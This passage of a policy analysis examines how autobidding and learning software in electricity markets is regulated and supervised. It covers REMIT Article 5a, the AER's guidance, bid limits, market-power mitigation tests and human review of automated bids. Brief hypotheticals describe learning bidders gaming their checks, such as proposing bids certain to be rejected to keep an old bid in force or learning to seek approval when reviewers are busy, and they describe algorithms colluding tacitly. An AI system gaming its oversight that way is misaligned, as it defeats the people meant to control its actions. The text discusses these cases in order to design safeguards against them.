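Article 5a applies when an algorithm sets at least one part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. This covers nearly every autobidder in an EU market, including those that follow fixed rules. Software that only forwards orders is exempt.

The trading company must have effective controls suited to its business. Its systems must have enough capacity, stay within trading limits, and avoid sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. The controls must also ensure that the software complies with REMIT and the exchange's rules. The company must test its systems fully, monitor them and plan for failures.

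A company that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator and ACER. The regulator can then ask the company to describe its trading strategies, parameters and limits, main controls and tests. A company whose bidding software learns its own strategy therefore needs to be able to describe that strategy, even though no person wrote it.

ACER states explicitly that the duty to notify also covers third-party products and the automated order tools that exchanges offer. A company that lets clients send orders directly to an exchange through its trading account has a separate duty to notify, and those clients must register as market participants themselves.

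Many companies seem not to have met these duties. Only 671 of the 21,169 registered participants, about 3 per cent, had told ACER that they traded by algorithm. ACER contrasts this with the exchange EPEX, where automated systems accounted for 70 per cent of traded volume in 2024, up from 44 per cent in 2020. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a few large companies can produce most of the volume and many registered companies hardly trade. Only 2,812 participants were active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026. If all 671 were among them, they would make up 24 per cent of active participants, which still seems low.

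Article 5a is binding, but the penalties for breaching it are less certain than those for manipulation. The revised REMIT sets minimum levels for the maximum fines under several articles, but not under Article 5a. Each member state must still provide effective penalties for breaches, so the consequences can differ from country to country.

### What the Australian regulator expects

Australia has no equivalent of Article 5a. In August 2026 the AER instead published a compliance bulletin setting out what it considers good practice. The AER states that the bulletin has no legal force and that only the courts can interpret the law definitively.

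The bulletin tells owners to investigate a provider before signing a contract and to make sure they can adapt the software to their circumstances. They should then regularly check that it still complies, keep track of updates and faults, and have a fallback in case it fails. The AER considers it higher risk to send automated bids straight to AEMO if the owner cannot check or change them. This applies to an owner's own software as well as a provider's.

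The AER also expects bids made through a provider to be independent, based on each owner's technical limits, portfolio and commercial intentions. It warns that companies and individuals involved in cartels or concerted practices risk civil or criminal penalties.

The owner remains liable for a misleading bid from a provider's software, but the provider may also be liable if it was directly or indirectly involved in the breach. A contract can require the provider to reimburse some of the owner's losses, but it can't change who is answerable to the regulator.

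| Expectation | Source | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, testing, monitoring and notification | REMIT Article 5a | Yes |
| Describe strategies and limits when asked | REMIT Article 5a | Yes |
| No false or misleading bids; plant able to deliver | National Electricity Rules | Yes |
| No cartels or concerted practices | Australian competition law | Yes |
| Investigate and audit the provider | AER bulletin | No |
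| Keep the ability to check or change automated bids | AER bulletin | No |
| Certify each bidding model and be able to suspend it | AER consultation paper | No, only proposed |

Following the bulletin's non-binding parts would help an owner defend itself if it were accused of having no reasonable basis for a bid. A regulator could also use the bulletin to show that the owner had been warned.

### Where the Australian reviews stand

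The last row of the table comes from the AER's consultation in March 2026. The AER suggested requiring companies to test, certify and keep records of each autobidding or AI model, and to recertify it after any material change. Companies would also have to be able to suspend, limit or amend any model at any time. Under a broader duty, they would need enough staff and technical resources to prevent manipulative conduct within and across markets.

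These ideas arose during a review of the AER's rebidding guideline. The AER had to finish that review by 30 September 2026 to account for new rules on small energy resources, and planned to publish a draft in June (AER 2026). It has since postponed the revision. The bulletin's suggestions on records will not become requirements until the AER amends the guideline. The wider duties would probably need new rules from the Australian Energy Market Commission.

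The commission's staff raised the possibility of algorithmic collusion in a July 2024 working paper. So did the 2025 draft report of the Nelson Review, a government-commissioned review of the NEM's wholesale market. The AER shares their concern, particularly about shared software, and says the existing rules may not directly address collusive behaviour.

### Should algorithms have their own rules?

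Ordinary bans on manipulation and cartels already apply to software. Supporters of extra rules point out that those bans take effect only after the harm, and that some depend on intent or agreement, which a learned strategy may not involve. A regulator can check whether a company tested its software, and whether anyone can stop it, without proving intent or agreement. Extra rules also help regulators find out which companies use which software. From 29 October 2027, reports of European electricity trades will have to identify any algorithm behind the trades. This could reveal that companies depend on the same software, but only if customers of the same product report codes that regulators can match.

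Better information will be of limited use unless regulators can analyse it. ACER already collects more than 80 million records a day. At a workshop that ACER and the European Commission held in June 2026, 73 per cent of the 70 people who voted agreed that algorithmic trading calls for more automated market surveillance, including the use of AI (ACER, 2026).

One objection to Article 5a is that it is too broad, since it covers every algorithm from a wind farm's simple forecasting rule to a bidder that learns from its rivals. It requires controls "suitable to the business", which allows simpler controls on simpler software but leaves companies unsure how much is enough. Heavy compliance costs could also push small battery owners towards a few large providers, which would worsen the concentration that worries the AER.

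Restrictions could also reduce the benefits of automation. ACER lists more liquidity, smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, and fewer human errors, though it takes much of this list from EU legislation on financial markets. *ACER highlights ‘balanced approach’ to regulate algo trading in energy markets* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the agency wants to keep these benefits while enforcement adapts to the speed and scale of trading.

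The case for requiring companies to test their software and be able to stop it is strong, because both duties are useful whatever causes the harm. A duty to certify that software won't collude would be much harder to meet, since passing a simulation is weak evidence of how the software will behave with rivals that weren't in it. Certification also needs a workable definition of the material changes that require a new certificate. If every update counts, a bidder that retrains each night would need a new certificate every day, but if routine retraining never counts, its strategy could change completely under the original certificate.

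## Setting limits on what the software may bid

A bid limit restricts the prices, volumes or strategies that bidding software can use. It applies in all conditions, including those nobody thought to test in a simulation. A separate program enforces the limit, so the optimiser can't trade it off against profit. Companies set limits for their own software, and market operators set them for every seller. These limits are good at stopping errors and reducing the harm from market power, but few of them make coordination harder.

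### Keeping the limit out of the optimiser's reach

In the safest design, the optimiser only proposes bids. A second program checks each proposal against the limits, and only that program can submit bids to the market operator. The optimiser can read the limits, but only named people can change them.

The second program needs its own measurements. If it takes the battery's available capacity from the optimiser, an error in that figure will corrupt both the bid and the check. It should read the figure from the battery's control system instead.

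The optimiser still has to plan within the limits. Otherwise it may store 100 MWh for an evening when the check will let it sell only 60 MWh. Learning software should also train with the limits in place. Xu and colleagues' agents earned about a third less than the maximum profit when a later step sorted or clipped their bids.

Learning software could also exploit the check itself. If a rejected proposal leaves the previous bid in force, the software could keep an outdated bid in the market by proposing something the check is certain to reject. Repeated rejections should therefore raise an alarm, even if each rejection is correct.

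### Limits that a company can set

Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice* (2026), which the power exchange wrote with energy companies including RWE and Vattenfall, recommends assessing each algorithm separately and choosing limits to suit it. The table applies four common limits to a 100 MW battery, using invented figures.

| Limit | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar (a lowest and highest permitted price) | Offers to sell at $0–1,000; bids to charge at no more than $150 | Withholding at $999 |
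| Maximum volume | No more than the capacity available now | Offering too little |
| Position limit | Always keep 20 MWh for commitments already made | Gains on contracts held elsewhere in the company |
| Order-to-trade ratio | No more than 20 orders for each completed trade | One misleading order a day |

The ceiling on charging bids is a simple safeguard that stops an optimiser from bidding to charge "at almost any cost" when it forecasts a price spike. A maximum volume does not prevent withholding, so a company also needs a minimum. Nord Pool recommends that a company offer all its available capacity across its markets combined, unless it has a legitimate reason not to.

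The order-to-trade ratio suits exchanges where orders trade continuously, and might have stopped the bots that flooded the Spanish exchange. It makes less sense in the NEM, where only the last bid before the deadline counts. A company there could instead limit how often the software offers capacity at a low price for a future interval and then moves it to a high price band shortly before dispatch.

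Nord Pool also suggests a temporary limit for new software, such as 10 per cent of its intended trading volume for the first 100 hours. This reduces the cost of a bug. But a battery that can bid only 10 of its 100 MW will hardly move the price, so a trial without problems is little evidence of how the software would use market power at full size.

### One bid through the check

Suppose a 100 MW battery has only 80 MW available because some of its equipment is out of service. Its stored energy is worth $280 per MWh, and the lowest price band that covers this is $300. The check applies three rules:

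1. The bid can't exceed the available capacity. The check trims an excess of up to a quarter and rejects anything larger.
2. No capacity can go above the lowest band that covers the documented value of the stored energy.
3. In the last 15 minutes, capacity can't move to a higher band unless that value has changed since the previous bid.

At 6:50 p.m., the software proposes a bid of 90 MW at $300 for 7 p.m. The check trims it to 80 MW and submits it. Other proposals would have had different results:

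| Proposed bid | Result |
|---|---|
| 80 MW at $300 | Accept |
| 90 MW at $300 | Trim to 80 MW |
| 800 MW at $300 | Reject, since other figures may be wrong too |
| 80 MW at $5,000, with the energy still worth $280 | Reject |
| 80 MW at $500, after a new forecast raises the value to $450 | Accept |

The check trims volumes but not prices. If it cut the $5,000 offer to $300, the battery might sell energy that the optimiser had reserved, and the rest of the evening's schedule would no longer make sense.

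Rejecting a bid isn't always safe either. If the bid in force was submitted before the equipment failed, it still offers 100 MW, which the battery can't deliver. Rejecting the $5,000 proposal would leave that bid in place. The check therefore needs its own fallback bid, in this case 80 MW at $300.

Nord Pool describes a similar tool that holds a suspicious order until a trader confirms it. That works for an auction that closes once a day. But in the NEM, prices can jump to the cap within a single interval, leaving traders little time to respond, as OptiGrid's Karimi says in Energy-Storage.news' *NEM-specific battery optimisers capture more revenue during AU$20,300/MWh NSW price spike*. The fallback therefore has to be set up in advance.

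### Tying offers to a documented cost

The second rule works only if the $280 estimate of the stored energy's value is sound. That estimate came from a forecast with an 80 per cent chance of a $100 price and a 20 per cent chance of a $1,000 price. Suppose the forecast assumes that this battery will hold back its own energy, which raises the chance of the $1,000 price to 40 per cent. The stored energy then appears to be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $460. The check would allow an offer at $500, and the records would show a cost that the battery's own withholding had created.

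To avoid this circularity, the limit calculation should assume that the battery offers its energy at cost. A large battery may need two forecasts, one for planning its sales and one for calculating the limit.

Despite this weakness, a limit that follows the documented value is usually better than a fixed one. If a storm raises the expected evening price to $4,000, a battery held to a fixed $500 limit could sell all its energy in the afternoon, when the grid needs it less.

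### Restricted inputs and separate client data

A company can also limit what information its software can use. Nord Pool recommends recording the information that each algorithm uses and excluding anything that might be inside information, such as data on maintenance or unplanned outages. If traders receive such information but the algorithm doesn't, the company should be able to prove that the algorithm didn't use it.

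An owner might remove rivals' individual bids from the software's inputs to make coordination harder. This may achieve little, because some of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's agents learned to punish undercutting without seeing those bids.

When several clients use the same provider, the most important restriction is keeping their data separate. Nord Pool suggests asking how the provider keeps each client's data confidential from other clients and from the provider itself, who can access the trading server, and whether the provider logs access and changes. It also suggests asking how the algorithm behaves when it interacts with an identical or similar one, the question most relevant to coordination.

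Shared forecasting models, price-impact settings or revenue objectives can link clients' bids even when their files are stored separately, so the contract should cover these as well as the files. Public data doesn't need to be separated, and sharing a weather forecast is probably worth the small risk.

### Price caps and automatic mitigation

The simplest limit a market operator can set is a price cap. The NEM's cap of $20,300 per MWh is far above the running cost of almost any plant, so it stops only the most extreme prices. Several US operators also use automatic mitigation, replacing a high offer with an estimate of the seller's cost before calculating the clearing price. *Predicting Strategic Energy Storage Behaviors* (2023) distinguishes the structural approach, which tests whether a seller has market power, from the conduct-and-impact approach, which tests whether the seller has used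 it.

PJM, which runs the electricity market in much of the eastern United States, uses a structural method called the three-pivotal-supplier test. A seller fails if the market could not meet demand without that seller and the two largest other sellers. Suppose a full power line leaves 100 MW of demand for local sellers, who have 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 MW. To test the smallest, the operator removes its 20 MW and the 60 and 50 MW of the two largest, which leaves only 70 MW. The smallest seller fails, although the other four could easily meet demand without it.

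The conduct test compares an offer with a reference level, which is the operator's estimate of what the seller would offer under competition. Under the *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures* of NYISO, New York's grid operator, an offer normally fails if it exceeds the reference by more than 300 per cent or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. If the reference is $60, the limit is $160, so an offer of $190 fails. In the impact test, the operator calculates the market price with the $190 offer and again with $60 in its place. It replaces the offer with $60 only if the $190 offer raises the market price by more than a set amount.

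New York uses a tighter threshold when a full line protects local sellers. NYISO calculates it as

threshold = 2% × average price × 8,760 / constrained hours

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. With an average price of $50 and 500 constrained hours, the threshold is $17.52. A seller that raised the price by that much in all 500 hours would add $1, or 2 per cent, to the average price over the year.

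In Case A, both sellers would fail the three-pivotal-supplier test, because demand is 100 MW, each seller has 100 MW, and removing both leaves no supply. The operator would replace their €50 offers with their cost of €20, and the price would fall to that level. New York's ordinary conduct test would let the €50 offers pass, because it allows offers of up to €80 when the reference is €20. A structural test can therefore stop coordinated prices without proof of coordination, provided that the operator knows the sellers' costs.

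Timing can create a gap in either system. PJM sometimes schedules plants before its day-ahead market because it expects difficult conditions. Monitoring Analytics' *Offer Capping for Resources Scheduled Prior to the Day Ahead Energy Market* (2025), by PJM's independent market monitor, warns that the owners of these plants can still update their bids. An autobidder given the schedule as an input could learn to raise its offer when its plant is selected early. New York has a stricter limit for some plants selected for reliability, for example when no other company could meet the need. Their offers can exceed the reference by only 10 per cent or $10, whichever is greater, so a plant with a $60 reference could offer at most $70.

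### Estimating a battery's cost

To set a reference level for a battery, an operator has to predict what the stored energy would earn later. *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders* (2024) notes that CAISO's rules account for these later earnings by including in the reference level the highest price predicted for a period equal to the battery's discharge duration. The operator's prediction may still differ from the owner's.

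Suppose the operator values stored energy at $150 per MWh, the owner correctly values it at $280, and the current price is $200. Automatic mitigation cuts the owner's offer to $150, so the battery sells. The owner gives up an average of $80 per MWh, and the grid has less stored energy for the evening.

Mitigation can also affect charging. If the operator lowers an owner's bid to buy energy, the battery may not be full by evening. *On the Impact of Alternative Settlement Rules for State-of-Charge-Limited Resources* (2026) reports CAISO's finding that this happens less than 1 per cent of the time for most batteries. But it happens more often in the sunny hours just before the evening peak, when a full battery matters most.

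Sellers can ask for a higher reference. ISO New England, which runs the market in six states, normally requires supporting cost data by 5 p.m. on the second business day before delivery. It has faster procedures for late events and fuel prices, but a battery's opportunity cost can change every five minutes. Approving a formula and its data sources in advance would be more practical, because the limit could then update with the forecast.

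For an ordinary generator, New York's grid operator prefers a reference price based on the seller's own accepted bids over the previous 90 days. It doesn't use this method for batteries, and may instead consult the owner about costs. It also checks the gap between a battery's lowest and highest bid prices. Suppose the reference prices are $30 for charging and $90 for discharging, a gap of $60, and the battery bids –$10 to charge and $155 to discharge. The discharge bid is only $65 above its reference, so it would pass if checked alone. But the gap between the two bids is $165, which exceeds the reference gap by more than the $100 allowed, so the pair fails. Checking the gap makes sense because an owner can keep a battery idle by bidding very little to buy energy as well as by asking a lot to sell it.

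*Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* (2025) proposes more precise limits, under which a battery's highest permitted offer varies by location, falls as the battery fills, and rises when future demand is more uncertain. In simulations of an eight-zone New England grid, these limits lowered system costs and raised storage profits when batteries were withholding heavily. The benefits grew with the amount of withholding and storage.

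*Predicting Strategic Energy Storage Behaviors* proposes estimating a battery's costs and physical limits from its past market activity. This could help an operator that lacks the owner's data, but a battery that has always withheld power might appear to have high costs.

Forbidding all withholding would also be a mistake. *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders* finds that storage owners who don't intend to use market power may still hold back energy because the future is uncertain, and that this can lower the whole system's costs.

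### Lower caps and advance contracts

A lower price cap reduces the harm from coordination but doesn't make coordination less stable. In Case A, two sellers with costs of €20 share demand of 100 MW. Lowering the cap from €50 to €35 changes the figures as follows:

| | Cap of €50 | Cap of €35 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' hourly overpayment | €3,000 | €1,500 |
| Each seller's profit if both bid at the cap | €1,500 | €750 |
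| Profit from undercutting for one hour | Almost €3,000 | Almost €1,500 |
| Minimum discount factor, δ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The high price lasts if 750/(1 − δ) is at least 1,500, so δ must again be at least 0.5. Undercutting doubles a seller's profit for an hour at any cap above cost, so the minimum δ doesn't depend on the size of the markup.

Selling electricity in advance at a fixed price does change the calculation. If each seller has already sold 25 of its 50 MW this way, it benefits from a high market price only on the other 25 MW. Keeping the price at €50 instead of €20 then earns it an extra €750 an hour, down from €1,500, while undercutting still brings in an extra €1,500 for one hour. The minimum δ therefore rises to 0.67. If each seller has sold all 50 MW in advance, neither gains anything from the high price.

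Since δ for one hour is about 0.99999, partial contracts would help mainly by shrinking the reward. Contracts also expire. RenewEconomy reports that the Australian Energy Market Commission's staff suggested contracts as a short-term remedy for algorithmic collusion, but warned that they would become more expensive if software gradually pushed prices up. The staff also hoped that home batteries would respond to high prices and make collusion less profitable, but home batteries controlled by the same software as large ones would add less competition.

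### Limits on memory, rebidding and information

Removing most of the memory and patience from Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's agents stopped the punishments but did not consistently lower bids. A memory limit is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on market power. A memory limit would also have to cover retraining, because software that retrains every night can learn its rivals' behaviour even if it remembers nothing during the day.

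Restricting rebids slows retaliation, but software that gives enough weight to future profits could keep the price high in Case A even if rivals took a day to respond. Restrictions could also make batteries much harder to operate. The Australian Financial Markets Association's *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), a submission to the AER, argues that batteries need frequent rebids to manage their charge across several markets. But some of the association's members worry that late rebids can disconnect dispatch from efficient prices.

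The pattern that Eschenbaum found among batteries with the same provider appeared mainly in rebids made within 15 minutes of dispatch. Banning those rebids might just move the withholding earlier. It would also block useful changes, since most late battery rebids in the NEM move capacity to lower prices. A rule could instead allow late moves to lower prices and require a documented cause for late moves to higher ones. Software might then learn to start with very high offers and lower them selectively, so the rule would also need to limit the opening bid.

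Publishing less information makes it harder for sellers to monitor one another, but it could also undo the improvement in bidding that Eschenbaum found after the NEM began publishing battery charge levels. Publishing bids later would probably hinder people who study their rivals more than software that can infer from its own sales and the clearing price that a rival has undercut it.

Regulators could also limit the share of a region's batteries that one provider serves. Ordinary ownership rules would not address the problem, because batteries that use the same provider can belong to different companies. In the intervals behind Eschenbaum's result, the battery capacity near the clearing price that used the provider in question belonged to an average of 2.2 separate companies. About 83 per cent of the profit that the bidder protected for other batteries belonged to other companies. The result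 appeared once a provider had about 30 per cent of the battery capacity near the clearing price, but that share can change every five minutes, so a regulator would need a steadier measure. It would also need a register of which software each battery uses, and a way to tell when two brands run the same model. A small region may not have enough good providers to make a strict limit workable.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

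Few researchers have tested remedies against coordination in an electricity market, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou leave the question to future work. Zhang (2023) tested four remedies on simulated Q-learning bidders in an undergraduate thesis, *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*. Eschenbaum and Greber tested changes to a local trading platform, but their simulations concern market power, not collusion.

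| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a bidder that maximises social welfare (Zhang) | No satisfactory improvement |
| Limit battery and output capacity (Zhang) | No satisfactory improvement |
| Tax bidders, or reward and punish them (Zhang) | Higher social welfare |
| Split storage among more than three owners (Eschenbaum and Greber) | Most of the 6% rise in grid costs disappears |
| Price local trades at a mid-market rate (Eschenbaum and Greber) | Almost no incentive to withhold, but none to store energy purely for resale either |

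These results and the earlier pricing experiments give the most support to having more independent owners and more varied software. Neither remedy requires a regulator to estimate anyone's costs. Zhang's taxes and rewards are promising but harder to apply, because a regulator can't measure social welfare in a real market the way researchers can in a simulation. The mid-market result is a warning that a rule can remove the profit from withholding by removing much of the reason to own a battery.

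### Where limits fail

An optimiser calculates the most profitable bid its limits allow. If New York's conduct test allows offers of up to $160 for a plant whose reference is $60, a seller with market power has a good reason to offer exactly $160. The limit prevents a higher offer but still allows a markup of 167 per cent. A supervisor should therefore track how often bids reach a limit, because if they do so most evenings, the limit is effectively setting the price.

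A cap can also give sellers an obvious price to settle on. In Case A, a published cap of €50 makes it easier for sellers to arrive at the same high price without talking. The risk is greater when a shared provider sets the limit. If every client accepts a default minimum offer of $300, the provider has created a common price floor, much like the discount cap that the Lithuanian booking system imposed on travel agencies. Owners should set their own values and be especially wary of any default that prevents a price cut.

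Bids that each comply with every limit can still do harm together. NYISO looks for physical withholding above 10 per cent of a generator's capability or 5 per cent of the total held by a company and its affiliates, among other thresholds. Suppose five unrelated owners each have one 200 MW battery and hold back 9 MW, or 4.5 per cent. Each stays below both thresholds, but together they withhold 45 MW, which may be enough to bring an expensive gas plant into use. Customers of the same software provider aren't affiliates merely because they share it, so a test based on ownership wouldn't add up their bids. The provider can add them up, but if it uses the total to adjust each client's bids, it creates the link between clients that data separation should prevent. It is safer for a monitor with no role in bidding to do this check.

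Each of the misleading 7 p.m. bids described earlier could also fall within a fixed price collar, so only a limit on the sequence of bids would catch the change over time.

Finally, a limit can hold down a price that reflects a real shortage. PJM also runs auctions in which it pays sellers to make capacity available in future years. In its auction for 2026/27, the whole region failed the three-pivotal-supplier test, so PJM used the lower of each existing plant's offer and its approved cap. PJM still bought less capacity than it needed to meet its reliability requirement. The price reached the auction's overall cap of US$329.17 per MW per day, up from US$269.92 a year earlier, according to Concentric Energy Advisors' *PJM's latest capacity auction hits price cap*.

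The caps on individual sellers were reasonable, because sellers have the most market power during a shortage. The overall cap is harder to judge, because it saved customers money but weakened the incentive to keep old plants open, build new ones or reduce demand. A battery owner faces a similar choice on a smaller scale when setting bid limits. Limits chosen in an ordinary month may block sensible bids in a crisis, and members of the Australian Financial Markets Association say there is little experience of how autobidders behave under stress. Replaying past price spikes through the check would show which legitimate bids it would have stopped.

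## Deciding who approves the software, its changes and its unusual bids

A limit works without anyone watching, but people still have to choose it and decide what happens when the software changes or bids strangely. A company with an autobidder has to decide who approves the software's release, any material change to it, and any single bid or setting that crosses an approval threshold. A procedure that works for one of these decisions can be useless for another, because a committee can spend weeks on a release, while a trader in the NEM may have less than four minutes to judge a bid.

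### Approval before release

Nord Pool's best-practice guide sets out an approval process for new algorithms. It is voluntary industry guidance, and a company can comply with REMIT without following it. The guide suggests that the approver should see:

- a plain-language description of what the algorithm does, and in which markets
- a test report, including the problems that testers found and solved
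- an assessment of its effect on the market, including under stress and alongside the company's other strategies
- the proposed settings and limits
- the names of the people who can deploy or adjust it
- the plan for monitoring, stopping and restarting it.

The plain-language description is harder to write for a learned policy, because nobody wrote the bidding rule. The developer could add worked cases showing what the software bids when a rival's plant fails, a power line reaches its limit, or the forecast is badly wrong. An approver who has never written code can then ask, for example, why a battery held back 40 MW in one case.

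A committee or a single person can give the approval. Nord Pool recommends that it ideally involve senior management, risk, legal, compliance and IT. A company with one battery may not have all these departments, but it can at least avoid giving the decision to a trader whose bonus depends on the software. Nord Pool also advises against tying compliance staff's pay directly to the trading department's results.

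The approver can accept a range for each setting instead of one value. If the approved range for the offer ceiling is $500 to $1,000, a trader can raise the ceiling from $600 to $800 without seeking approval again. The tests should then cover every combination of the ranges' top and bottom values. Four settings make 16 combinations, which a simulator can run easily but a tester is unlikely to try in full by hand.

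Nord Pool's trial period comes after approval and doesn't replace testing. Nord Pool gives 100 hours at 10 per cent of the trading mandate as example figures to adjust. A hundred hours is just over four days, which could easily pass without a price spike. It would be sensible to raise the share in steps, each with its own approval, and to delay the last step until the software has been through at least one evening of tight supply.

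Software from a provider should go through the same process. An exchange may have approved the software's technical connection, but that approval does not show that its bids are lawful. The buyer therefore needs somebody who understands the product well enough to question the provider's tests.

### What counts as a material change

Nord Pool recommends repeating the approval for any material change, including a substantial update from a provider, but doesn't define "material". Some changes clearly qualify, such as a new objective, a new data source, or a different assumption about how the battery's sales affect the price. For a bidder built on a language model, rewording the instructions should also count, because Fish and colleagues found that small differences in wording could change prices substantially.

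Approving software that retrains every night is harder, because its code can stay the same while its bids change. The company could approve the training procedure once and then test each night's version automatically. Suppose it tests each version on 1,000 past intervals and requires a person's consent only if the bids differ from the approved version's in more than 5 per cent of them. A version that differs in 30 intervals, or 3 per cent, can go live without anyone's consent.

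Each new version has to be compared with the last version a person approved. If it is compared only with the previous night's version, a 3 per cent change each night never reaches the threshold, yet after ten nights the software could be bidding differently in up to 30 per cent of the test intervals.

The company should set a stricter threshold for changed bids in shortage intervals, because even if only 1 per cent of all bids change, every one of those changes could be withholding during a shortage. It should also keep the test intervals out of the training data and add new ones as the market changes.

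A plant closure, a new power line or a large new client of the software provider should trigger a fresh review, even if the software has not changed. If a nearby coal plant closes, a battery may become a pivotal supplier, and an optimiser approved when the battery had little market power can then profit from withholding. The same applies when several neighbouring batteries adopt the same product.

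### How many bids a person can check

The NEM has 288 five-minute intervals a day. If the software refers 2 per cent of them to a person, each battery needs about six approvals a day. Twenty batteries need about 115, which take nearly six hours at three minutes each.

One person could just about manage that if the referrals came evenly, but they won't. If half come between 5 p.m. and 8 p.m., the reviewer has about 173 minutes of work in 180 minutes. If a new forecast triggers a referral for all 20 batteries at once, the reviews take an hour, but the next interval starts within five minutes. pdView's software submits its bid four minutes into the interval, which leaves time for one three-minute review if the calculation is quick.

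A company therefore has to be selective. Price is a poor basis for selection, because 1 MW offered at $15,000 may matter much less than 200 MW offered at $400. It is better to estimate the harm a bid could do. A review is worth its cost if

p × c × H > w

where *p* is the chance that a referred bid is harmful, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *H* is the harm it would do and *w* is the cost of the review. Three minutes at $100 an hour cost $5. If one referred bid in 100 is harmful and the reviewer catches half of those, *H* has to exceed 5 / (0.01 × 0.5) = $1,000.

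Suppose a bid withholds enough capacity to raise the price by $3 per MWh in a region using 6,000 MW. Over five minutes, customers buy 500 MWh and pay an extra $1,500, so the bid deserves a review. But Eschenbaum estimated a median price effect of only AU$1.28 per MWh for withholding by batteries with a shared provider, which would cost customers AU$640 in the same example. A review threshold of $1,000 per five-minute interval would miss that conduct even if it happened every evening. Catching small, repeated effects also requires a threshold for the daily or weekly total.

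Before adopting a threshold, the company can replay last year's bids to see how many the threshold would have sent for review in the busiest hour. If that is more than its reviewers could have handled, the company needs more reviewers, a higher threshold or a different kind of approval.

Approving settings is often a better use of people's time. According to Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), a trader's change to a setting often triggers the automated rebid. Band prices in the NEM lock at 12:30 p.m. on the day before, so a manager can review the bands and limits for 20 batteries that morning, with hours to ask questions. This approval settles which prices are available to the software, though not which band it uses later.

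### Consent, default bids and later review

Suppose a battery is offering 80 MW at $300 per MWh for 7 p.m. At 6:50 p.m., a storm forecast raises the estimated value of its stored energy to $4,000 per MWh, and the software proposes moving the 80 MW to the $5,000 band. The proposal passes the automatic check because the documented value has changed, but the company requires a person to approve any offer above $1,000.

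| Method | What happens at 7 p.m. if nobody has looked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | The $300 offer stands | The battery may sell energy that the grid will need more later |
| Default bid | A bid chosen in advance applies | Someone has to choose a default that suits very different evenings |
| Later review | The $5,000 offer goes in | Any harm is already done |

Waiting for consent can be expensive. A battery discharging at 80 MW delivers about 6.7 MWh in five minutes. If the price is $300/MWh and the forecast is right, the battery gives up $3,700 on each MWh, or about $24,700 per five-minute interval.

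The company can limit the loss by setting a default bid in advance. For example, if the reviewer doesn't answer within two minutes, half the capacity could stay at $300 and half move to $5,000. That halves the loss if the forecast is right and still leaves 40 MW on offer at the old price if it is wrong. The default should never be the software's own proposal, because the reviewer's silence would then count as approval, and software that learns from results could learn that its requests succeed most often when the reviewer is busy.

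Similarly, Nord Pool recommends that traders submit an approximate "safety bid" well before the deadline and update it later, so that a usable bid is already in place if the connection fails.

Later review is the only method that scales to thousands of bids, and it gives the reviewer time to look for patterns. But it can't undo a misleading bid, so it suits conduct that does only a little harm each time. For most companies, the best combination is probably prior consent for releases and settings, a default for the few bids that could do serious harm at once, and later review for the rest.

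### How well people supervise automated decisions

Experiments in other fields suggest that a person who approves bids all day may be a weak check on the software. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that watched the instruments and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had the aid noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. Some also followed wrong advice from the aid that contradicted instruments they knew were reliable.

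Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found the same errors among experts and novices. Complacency was most likely when other tasks competed for people's attention, as they do on most trading desks during a price spike.

Approving a flagged bid is like dismissing a warning. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts about the drugs they were prescribing. Many of the overrides were justified, because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient. But doctors who rightly dismiss most alerts can easily dismiss an important one too.

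The bidding example has the same problem. If one referred bid in 100 is harmful, the reviewer of 20 batteries should approve about 114 bids a day and reject one. To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, a company can insert a few obviously bad test bids, which are blocked from reaching the market, and count how many the reviewers approve.

A reviewer also needs an understandable reason for the bid. Members of the Australian Financial Markets Association complain that the reasons some autobidders attach to their rebids do not adequately explain the bids' purpose. If the screen shows only "changed forecast", having three minutes to review the bid won't help. The screen should show the old and new bids, the figure that changed, and the estimated effect on the price.

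People do intervene in automated bidding in the NEM. Fluence says that companies have at least one trader on shift around the clock. It also says that on several days of extreme prices in June 2025, many batteries rebid less often than usual and used a narrower range of prices, which it attributes to human control. Fluence gives no figures, but its account is plausible and suggests that traders tighten the settings for a whole evening rather than judge each bid.

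### Alarms, stopping and restarting

Nord Pool recommends an automatic alarm, possibly an audible one, whenever an algorithm crosses a preset limit. A company without night staff can pay someone else to watch the alarms, but it remains responsible for the bids. Whoever is watching must have access to the stop function, which has to work remotely and during an internet failure.

Stopping an autobidder is more complicated in the NEM than on an exchange where orders trade continuously. There, a stop function can withdraw the algorithm's orders, while a "suspend" function blocks new orders but leaves existing ones in place. In the NEM, the last bid stays in force until the trading day ends at 4 a.m. If a trader switches off the software at 6:50 p.m., the battery keeps offering 80 MW until then, even after it has run out of energy. The owner could then break the rule against offering more than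 the plant can deliver.

A stop function for the NEM therefore has to replace the bid as well as stop the software. A simple fixed-rule program can take over, offering whatever energy is available at approved prices and updating the quantity as the battery empties. This answers part of an objection from Neoen, the battery owner, which told the AER that a duty to be able to suspend any model at any time was "particularly concerning" because it can't manage its portfolio without these tools. Neoen is right that a person couldn't do the work by hand. But the main optimiser can also crash, so the company already needs a backup that can run its batteries for an evening.

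Nord Pool suggests considering an operator-presence check, also called a dead man's switch. At regular intervals, the software prompts the person on duty to confirm that they are there, and it stops trading if nobody answers. The fixed-rule program should then take over. People soon press an "OK" button out of habit, so a question such as "What is the battery's current charge?" is better because it at least makes them look at the screen.

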